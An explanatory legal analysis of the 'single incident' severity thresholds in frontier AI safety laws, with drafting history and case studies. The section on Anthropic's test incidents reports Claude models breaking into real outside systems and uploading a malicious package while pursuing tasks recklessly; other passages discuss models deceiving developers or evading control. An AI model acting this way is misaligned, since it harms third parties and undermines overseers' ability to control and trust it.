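# Single-incident severity thresholds in catastrophic AI risk laws and safety frameworks

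## What severity thresholds do in AI law

A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which a legal or company definition of grave risk begins to apply. Recent laws on the most capable artificial intelligence models use these thresholds to separate a small group of dangers, which developers must study and report, from the ordinary harms of any widely used product. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. The European Union's AI Act has no such figure and instead considers the kind of effect a model could have and how far that effect could spread. Both approaches cover a biological attack planned with a model's help, but they can differ on harm that adds up across millions of small incidents.

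### Frontier models and the documents around them

The American statutes use the term *foundation model* for a model with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to many tasks. California's act, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes computation the developer spends on later modifications, so, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, a model can pass the threshold after its original training has ended. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. Most of the duties discussed below apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

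The computing power and revenue thresholds determine which companies a law covers, while the severity threshold determines which risks those companies have to deal with under it. The EU AI Act also sorts models by computing power. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can designate further models on other grounds.

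A *safety framework* is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits the most serious risks of its models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an example template from the perspective of an imaginary developer. In the template, the developer identifies risks, analyses them, and then decides which are acceptable. The major developers were publishing such documents voluntarily before any state required them.

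A *usage policy* is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with a model. The developer enforces these rules itself, for instance by closing an account. Someone who has a chatbot write scam letters breaks a typical usage policy, but whether the developer's safety framework must also cover scam letters depends on how severe the harm is.

### The laws in force

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an overhauled version in March 2026, which takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

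| Law | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
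| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | 3% of global annual turnover |

Because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard. That standard may not last. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but the state laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

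For a year, providers of the most advanced models in Europe had duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a provider withdraw a model from the market. The Commission says these powers are reserved for cases where technical talks with a provider are not enough.

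### Why the laws separate grave from ordinary harm

A model that can attempt almost any task involving text or code can also contribute to almost any harm done with them. It can defame someone, give bad tax advice, reject a qualified job applicant or help a chemist make nerve gas. A law could in theory require the developer to assess and report on all of these harms before release, but the resulting documents would be enormous, and officials would have to search through less serious harms to find the catastrophic ones.

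How often a harm occurs also affects how much anyone can learn from experience. Lawmakers usually consider both the probability and the severity of a harm, and the *EU AI Act* (2024), in AGORA's text, defines risk as the combination of the two. Frequent, modest harms produce complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims, which regulators can use to work out what is going wrong. A very rare and very large harm produces little or no such evidence until it happens. That is a fair argument for making developers look for very large harms in advance. It is a weaker argument for letting them ignore frequent ones, since a new kind of fraud or bad advice can also spread for some time before it shows up in the statistics.

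In the findings at the head of SB 53, the California legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the catastrophes it fears, and says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 more generally as a way to gather evidence, since making rules too early may lock in bad policy and making them too late may leave people exposed. In their account, the companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check their claims.

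If the point of the law is to produce evidence, the severity threshold settles what the evidence will be about.

### The threshold as a gate

All three state statutes define *catastrophic risk*, and the definition includes a severity threshold. Most of the other provisions refer back to this term, so a risk triggers almost no duties unless it meets the definition.

The California act requires a large frontier developer preparing a new model to have a safety framework, defined as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The company therefore chooses the warning signs, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, for an outcome the legislature has defined. The framework also covers the company's safeguards, its use of outside testers, and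 the risks of running the model inside the company.

When releasing a model, the developer publishes a transparency report, which the industry often calls a model card. Every frontier developer must include some information unrelated to severity, namely the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

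The severity threshold applies least uniformly to incident reporting. The statutes list four kinds of *critical safety incident*, which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Two depend on catastrophic risk: harm from such a risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. The other two are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, and for these the death or bodily injury of one person is enough. But a large financial loss spread over many people would not by itself trigger a report.

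The term "catastrophic risk" also affects the scope of audits and whistleblower protections. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual outside audit of compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules, so the auditor will mostly look at how the company handles catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act also protects certain employees who disclose information about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. An employee worried about many small frauds would have to rely on another law for protection.

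None of this stops a company from releasing a model. New York's original act would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the term it then used, but the March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. The remaining duties are to examine certain risks, document how the company handles them, tell the public and the state, and follow what the company has written. Companies face penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. A developer may include other risks in its framework, and the California act encourages disclosures beyond what it requires, but the act creates no duty to look for risks outside the definition.

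Risks that do not meet the severity threshold are left mainly to usage policies and other law. The state acts require companies to disclose general restrictions on use but otherwise do little to regulate usage policies, leaving each company to decide what the restrictions should be. New York's act (New York State Senate, 2026) provides that its duties add to any others rather than replace them, so fraud is still illegal and a negligent company can still be sued. The frontier acts are an exception among state AI laws, most of which have dealt with bias, discrimination and consumer matters, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes.

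A harm below the threshold can still be illegal under criminal or consumer law, but those laws mostly deal with the person who caused the harm, after it has happened. The frontier acts place a duty on the company that trained the model, and much of that duty applies before the model is released to the public.

### Two ways of drawing the line

Under the American state laws, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could reach the casualty or property damage threshold and the model contributes in one of the listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This *single-incident test* appeals to the companies that must apply it because they can picture a particular disaster, estimate its casualties and damage, and compare the estimate with the threshold. The total harm a model causes over a year does not matter unless one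 incident reaches the threshold on its own.

The EU defines *systemic risk* by the kind and reach of an effect. The term covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples, much as an American list would, but also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. *Recital 110*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, adds harm to democratic processes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, a provider estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and then decides whether it is acceptable. This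 duty does not depend on a fixed number of deaths or dollars. The EU definition can therefore cover harms that the American one excludes, but what belongs in it is open to considerable argument.

### Cumulative harm

*Cumulative harm* is harm that becomes large only when many separate small harms are added together. An invented case shows how it fares under the single-incident test. Suppose that over one year a great many unconnected fraudsters use the same frontier model to write convincing messages from banks, landlords and relatives in trouble. Ten million people each lose $200. The total is

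10,000,000 × $200 = $2,000,000,000,

which is twice the property figure in the state laws. Yet no single loss is larger than $200. If each fraud is its own incident, the largest incident of the year falls short of the threshold by a factor of five million, and adding another ten million victims would not bring it any closer. A single attack in which a model, acting without human oversight, wiped out $1.1 billion of property in an afternoon would pass, at a little over half the total cost.

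Each fraud is still a crime, and it breaks the usage policy of any developer that forbids fraud. But few people will sue over $200, and a police force that sees a few hundred cases may have no reason to connect them to each other or to a particular model. The developer may be better placed to see the pattern. The state acts would not require it to assess the risk before release, describe it in a safety framework or report the frauds afterwards, even if its own staff had predicted the full $2 billion in losses. Under the EU's approach, the ten million victims would at least be relevant to reach, but whether this kind of fraud is a systemic risk depends on the Act's wording and on how providers and the AI Office apply it.

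## How the American definition of catastrophic risk works

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that began in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) placed it in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, as one long sentence followed by a few exclusions. A risk has to meet all of these tests:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
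2. The developer's work with a frontier model, whether developing, storing, using or deploying it, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or damage to and loss of property would exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or one of a few crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

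The act defines "property" and "frontier model" but not "material", "serious injury", "incident", "cyberattack" or "expert-level". Where the meaning is in doubt, courts are supposed to read the act broadly, in line with its purposes. But only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, so judges may get few chances to interpret these words. Until they do, each developer has to judge for itself what the words mean.

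### Risk and contribution

The definition concerns risk, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. It sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic is presumably material, and a one-in-a-trillion chance presumably is not. A company has to choose a cutoff between the two and justify it.

The incidents that developers must report include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Read literally, the definition covers only foreseeable risks, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen would not qualify under that heading, however many people it killed. The developer might still have to report it as a loss of control.

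A model can meet the contribution test without being the main cause of the harm. If a terrorist group uses a model's advice to fix a failing step in making a nerve agent, the group is more to blame than the developer, but the advice may still have contributed materially. The test also applies before a model's release, because the definition includes storage. If a developer keeps a dangerous model on a poorly protected server and thieves could copy and use it, the developer could create a catastrophic risk without offering the model to customers.

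### Casualties and property

The act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The wording appears to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not, because nothing in the act allows harm to people and damage to property to be combined.

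It is unclear whether a serious injury has to be physical. The act uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" alone includes severe mental illness. The definition could then cover chatbots that damage their users' mental health, but such cases would also have to meet the single-incident test and involve conduct on the list.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so cryptocurrency counts, and data and trade secrets probably do too. A fall in the value of equity does not count under section 22757.16. If a model steals $300 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lose $8 billion in value, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold.

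The act is less clear about lost income. A cyberattack that closed several ports for two weeks could cost businesses billions of dollars while damaging very little, and it is hard to say whether late cargo and missed sales count as a loss of property.

### What the single-incident test applies to

The act leaves "incident" undefined, which matters most for attacks that run for weeks or hit many victims in turn. The words "arising from a single incident" also come directly after the property damage threshold, with no comma, so a strict reader could apply them to property damage alone. Deaths from separate incidents would then count together.

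On this reading, deaths would not need to involve any of the listed conduct either, because the conduct list is attached to the same phrase. A foreseeable contribution to any 51 deaths would then be a catastrophic risk, which the legislature is unlikely to have meant. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois version and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at another firm, both put a comma before the phrase, which makes it apply to people and property alike.

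### The conduct list

A *conduct list* is the set of model behaviours that a statute names as the only ways catastrophic risk can arise. California's list has three items, which differ greatly in how they treat human involvement.

The weapons item applies when a model gives a person expert-level help in making or releasing one of the listed weapons. Conventional explosives are not listed, so a model that helped someone build a truck bomb would not meet this test, even if the bomb killed hundreds of people.

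A cyberattack or crime counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, but not manslaughter or arson. The act covers conduct that would be one of these crimes if a human had committed it, so a court does not have to decide whether a model can be a criminal. But murder and theft depend on what the offender intended. If a model running a chemical plant ignores a warning and 60 workers die, someone has to decide what intention to attribute to a hypothetical human who did the same thing. An honest mistake would not be murder, and the accident would fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded control.

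The act also doesn't say whose oversight counts. If any human's oversight counts, then a hacker who directs a model step by step is supervising it, and the attack is not on the list even if it destroys $5 billion of property. The hacker's oversight would not count if oversight is "meaningful" only when its purpose is to keep the model from doing harm. Counting any human seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it has the strange result that the act covers someone who uses a model to make a deadly virus but not someone who uses the same model to write destructive malware. It also makes coverage depend on how long the model works alone. A criminal who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work overnight has supervised it very little, so that attack might be covered.

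A model that evades the control of its developer or its user qualifies if harm on the required scale follows, even if the evasion involves no crime. A model that remains under its developer's control could therefore qualify by escaping a customer's control.

The conduct list also excludes the hypothetical case in which ten million people each lose $200 to fraud, because human fraudsters use the model to write their messages and the model is not acting without supervision. If a legislature dropped only the single-incident test, the $2 billion loss would still not count as a catastrophic risk. Any proposal to cover cumulative harm therefore has to address the conduct list as well.

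### Exclusions

The act excludes three sources of risk, in addition to the rule on equity.

The exclusion most likely to matter is for information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. If a model repeats what a chemistry textbook contains, the developer does not have to treat the answer as a source of catastrophic risk. The public source must be something other than a foundation model, so developers cannot excuse their own models by pointing to each other's. It is debatable whether the exclusion applies when a model collects facts from two hundred papers, discards the wrong ones and arranges the rest into a working procedure. Each fact is public, but the procedure may not be available anywhere in a similar form. The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it would not help a developer whose model carries out an attack itself.

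The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This would exempt a lawful U.S. military cyber operation that used a frontier model, but not the same operation by a foreign government.

The third exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems redundant, since such a risk already fails the contribution test, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

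### The New York and Illinois texts

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost exactly. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) spells out "fifty", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives both thresholds in figures. Apart from numbering, punctuation and a joining "or", the rest matches California's text word for word, including the conduct list and the three exclusions. All three states define property as tangible or intangible.

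Both states' bills also include the rule on equity. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly version of the amendments, puts it in a separate section, while an earlier text of the Illinois bill lists it among the penalties. The New York bill also adds a provision relevant to contribution, which preserves a large developer's ability to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm.

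Some law firms' summaries make the three laws look less alike than they are. Davis Wright Tremaine includes fraud among the listed crimes in Illinois, but the act's list does not contain the word. Morrison Foerster gives the list correctly. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the list includes theft by false pretense, a kind of fraud in which someone lies to an owner to obtain property. That would cover an unsupervised AI agent that persuaded a company's finance department to wire $1.2 billion to a fake supplier. It would not cover a model that forged a safety certificate, which is also fraudulent, because the model would not have taken anyone's property.

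Levi and colleagues report that New York has a 100-person threshold and covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Those figures come from the act's original version, which the March 2026 amendments replaced. A developer that relied on them would omit incidents with 51 to 99 victims from its New York assessments.

### Which duties depend on the definition

The table shows how much of each law does not apply to a risk that falls outside the definition. "All" means every frontier developer, including those with revenue of $500 million or less.

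| Duty | Developers | Depends on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Yes |
| Summarize risk assessments in the transparency report | Large | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of internal use | Large | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All | Yes |
| Protect certain employees who report a danger (California and Illinois) | All | Yes |
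| Protect the same employees when they report a violation of the act (California and Illinois) | All | No |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All | No |
| Report harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception that increases one | All | Yes |
| Report death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control | All | No |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts (New York and Illinois) | Large | No |

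The civil penalties for breaking the rules on publication, reporting and false statements apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer in California has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but section 22757.15 sets no fine for failing to do so, and New York's bill has the same gap.

The state laws also differ in how much detail they require in a safety framework. In California, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" each required topic, such as testing, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. New York's bill calls for a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them. Neither wording requires a particular safeguard. California also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

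California's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk. That definition uses the same severity thresholds but covers any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold for a frontier model, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models. The rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though the state's general whistleblower law still protects others.

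A danger that these employees report must also be a danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A model that could steal $2 billion in one incident might present a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety. An employee who wanted to disclose that risk might instead have to show that the company had broken the act. New York's act, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, has no whistleblower provisions.

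### Critical safety incidents

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, loss of control and tampering with or theft of model weights, require only one death or bodily injury, and the injury does not have to be serious. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if the model injured a single warehouse worker, but not if the model destroyed $900 million of equipment and hurt no one.

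Under the rule on model weights, a theft is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied every weight of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under this rule to tell the state until someone was hurt as a result. California's Labor Code version also includes thefts that lead to property damage or loss, but it helps determine which employees have protection and does not widen the duty to report.

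Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs. The model must be using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, and deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This provision is probably the acts' best chance of giving officials an early warning, but the severity threshold still applies, so developers would not have to report deception that made only small frauds more likely.

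The reporting deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois has a similar rule. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

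The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymized summaries of them each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports, but officials do not have to review them.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company blames North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies responsibility. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance traced the attack to June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The attackers also used fake job interviews and Binance's internal AI tooling. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that this tooling helped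 them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

The loss is easily large enough. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion. Even if none of the blocked money counts as lost, that leaves

$6.34 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.49 billion,

more than three times the threshold. Binance also said that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. If it used its own money, the loss moved from customers to the company but did not disappear.

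The theft probably meets the single-incident test too, because the hackers withdrew the money in one run that lasted nearly four hours. Binance called the attack a "multi-stage campaign" and denied that it was "a single isolated breach", but it was describing how the hackers got in, which can be seen as a long preparation for one incident.

The model's involvement is much harder to establish. The internal tool would have to run on a frontier model, and companies may well use smaller models for such tools. Its help would also have to be material. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert describes Binance's AI tools as part of the attack, which supports a material contribution but does not prove one. If the hackers could have reached the same engineers as easily by email, the tool made little difference. The coding tool that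 the engineer wanted in June is even weaker evidence, since it seems to have served only as bait.

Even if the tool made a material contribution, the incident must also involve conduct on the list. The theft did not involve the listed kinds of weapons, and a tool that follows a hijacker's instructions has not obviously evaded anyone's control. The remaining category is a cyberattack or theft without human supervision. The hackers appear to have directed the operation for months, so the attack does not qualify if any human's supervision counts. The best counterargument is that the hijacked tool may have carried out an important step by itself, with nobody checking it. Showing this would require detailed records of the tool's actions.

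On the published facts, a theft worth more than six times the property threshold, carried out partly through an AI tool, is probably not harm from a catastrophic risk under California's act. Even if it were, the act would require the frontier model's developer to report it, not Binance, unless Binance had trained the model itself. The developer may know much less than Binance about what happened.

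### Anthropic's break-ins during tests

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026 are almost the reverse. In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

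In this case the models were undoubtedly involved, and their conduct was close to the conduct on the list. The intrusions were cyberattacks in the ordinary sense. People had set up the tests, but supervising a real attack while believing it is a simulation is arguably not meaningful oversight. It is less clear whether the models evaded control, since they were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

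These cases fall below the threshold because none of them came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. They do not fit the other reporting categories well either. An intrusion that injures nobody is not reportable as a loss of control, and the deception category is a poor fit because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A frontier model can therefore break into a real company's computers without its developer having to report a critical safety incident to California.

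The break-ins could still affect what developers have to assess, even though all four fell well short of the threshold. The definition covers foreseeable risks, and after these disclosures it is harder for any developer to argue that a model attacking real systems during a test was unforeseeable. If a similar error could lead to an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, a large developer should include that risk in its assessments.

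## How "single incident" entered the statutes

The single-incident test was a late addition to frontier AI law. California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, did not include it, nor did New York's original RAISE Act or the early drafts of SB 53. By July 8, 2025, SB 53 had a looser version that also counted harm from one "scheme, or course of conduct", but legislators had removed those words by September 5.

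Two hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, a group uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and releases it on ten trains over two months. Each release kills or seriously injures 12 people, or 120 in all. In the second, thirty people, all strangers to one another, each make the agent with the same model's help and kill five people, for a total of 150 deaths. The table shows whether the risk of each case would have met the definition.

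| Text | Casualties | Money | Link required between harms | Ten releases by one group | Thirty unconnected killers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | None | Probably covered | Unclear |
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | None | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, original version (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None | Covered, with conditions | Covered, with conditions |
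| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and all three current laws | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | Probably not covered | Not covered |

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That first version already contained the words "single incident", but they excluded very little, because $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted whether it came from one incident or from "multiple related incidents". In the version the legislature passed in August, the equivalent phrase was "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

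The final bill used the term *critical harm* and gave four ways it could arise:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, a term the bill left undefined;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
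- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

None of the later laws has anything like the last item. That item could have covered the truck bomb that SB 53's conduct list leaves out. It probably would not have covered $2 billion of small frauds, since a lawyer would have to show that the frauds harmed public safety and security.

SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored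 whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message did not criticize the definition of critical harm.

### SB 53 as a whistleblower bill

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that planned a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) gives the text as of March 5. The defined term was now *critical risk*. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the financial threshold was more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The harm had to come through one of the four listed types of weapon, a cyberattack, a crime that a model committed with limited human intervention, or a model's escape from control.

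This draft did not require the deaths or losses to come from one event. The item on crimes covered any violation of the state's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as helping someone else commit one. An AI agent that defrauded ten million people of $200 each, with little human intervention, would have met the definition because the losses totaled $2 billion. The draft probably would not have covered human fraudsters who used a model only to write their messages, because the model would have been working under their direction.

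At this stage the definition only determined which employee disclosures the law would protect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March 27 version, gives the same definition and notes that the committee received no timely opposition. The lack of opposition is weak evidence that the industry could accept a law without a single-incident test, because the bill did not yet require developers to assess or publish anything about critical risk.

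### The July wording

In June 2025, a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its report on frontier AI policy. Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its recommendations to require large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk now determined what companies would have to do. The July 8 version was the first of these texts to limit which harms could be added together, by requiring that the deaths or damage involve a "dangerous capability" and come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

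This wording excluded the thirty unconnected killers, who share no plan or contact. It covered the group that attacked ten trains, because ten releases under one plan are a scheme even if each is a separate incident. It would also have covered a fraud ring that used an unsupervised agent to steal small sums from millions of people. The July draft therefore covered some cumulative harm, if the small harms were connected.

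The draft was also wider than the enacted law in other respects. Its definition of "dangerous capability" included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with or without human supervision. The crimes it covered were extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", a category in California law that includes arson and voluntary manslaughter, neither of which is on the current conduct list.

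The Binance theft would have fitted this draft much better than it fits the law. The hackers' months of preparation and their four-hour withdrawal would together clearly count as a scheme, and a hijacked AI tool that helped them reach engineers' devices would arguably have assisted in a cyberattack. It would still be unclear which model the tool ran on and how much it helped, but it would not have mattered whether the hackers were supervising it.

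Even so, the committee's staff described the July definition as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations". That is the closest the committee's analyses come to a reason for limiting how harms can be added together, and it refers to the longer wording, which still included schemes and courses of conduct.

The analysis justifies the list of dangerous capabilities in more detail. The governor's working group had advised lawmakers to focus on *marginal risk*, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. According to the staff, each listed capability would once have required expert knowledge. This is a reason to single out help with nerve agents, but it does not explain why the deaths must occur in a single incident. A model that enabled thirty amateurs to make a nerve agent separately would also pose a danger that search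 engines did not.

At the July 16 hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that moved the thresholds in different directions. They lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, which widened the definition. They also replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" and added a definition making clear that property could be intangible. This second change probably has little practical effect. It removed the explicit mention of money but made clear that theft counted as a loss, even when the stolen property was undamaged.

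### The deletion

The Assembly amended the bill on July 17, September 2 and September 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). One of these amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct", most likely the September 5 one, which seems to have been the largest rewrite. The Assembly's floor analysis of the September 2 version, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still describes safety and security protocols and a power for the attorney general to redefine "large developer". The September 5 amendment removed both.

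The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on September 11. It lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One of them folded the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. This required rewriting the end of the sentence that contained "scheme, or course of conduct", so the drafters may have removed the phrase at the same time.

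The list does not mention the deletion, and neither analysis explains it. An opponent may have asked for it, or a drafter may have thought the shorter phrase meant the same thing. The lack of an explanation is not good evidence for either possibility, because the July analysis does not explain why the casualty threshold was halved either. The September analysis repeats the old phrase "damage to rights in money or property" in its commentary, although its summary of the bill has the new one. Staff were updating long documents quickly and could easily have overlooked a few missing words.

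Legislators had little time to notice them. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September 11 hearing, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains that the bill had come back because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. The hearing took place six days after the final amendments, and she allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, so the main testimony could last at most eight minutes.

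### Other changes to what the definition did

Several of the thirteen changes made the severity threshold more important. The July 8 draft required developers to report any unauthorized access to model weights and any case of a model deceiving its developer outside a test, even if nobody was hurt. It also required them to report a loss of control that damaged property. If that version had become law, a foreign agency's theft of a frontier model's weights would have been reportable as soon as the developer discovered it. The September version added the conditions about injury and increased catastrophic risk that are now in the law.

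The July committee amendments also added an early-warning requirement that was later dropped. A developer would have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of the danger thresholds in the company's own safety protocol. Officials could have learned that a model was able to help with a biological weapon before anyone used it for that purpose.

For cyberattacks, the change in the conduct list probably mattered more than the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct". Assisting an attack no longer counted, and the model had to act without meaningful human supervision. A year-long hacking campaign that people directed throughout would probably not qualify even if the law still counted schemes. For weapons, the deletion mattered more. Expert help stayed on the list whether or not a person was in charge, so the ten train attacks are in doubt because of the missing phrase.

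### What opponents asked for

The floor analysis quotes a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". The association complained that the definition lacked objective thresholds and covered hypothetical scenarios, and it singled out evasion of human control as too abstract. It feared that a whistleblower or regulator could interpret such terms subjectively and penalize a responsible company.

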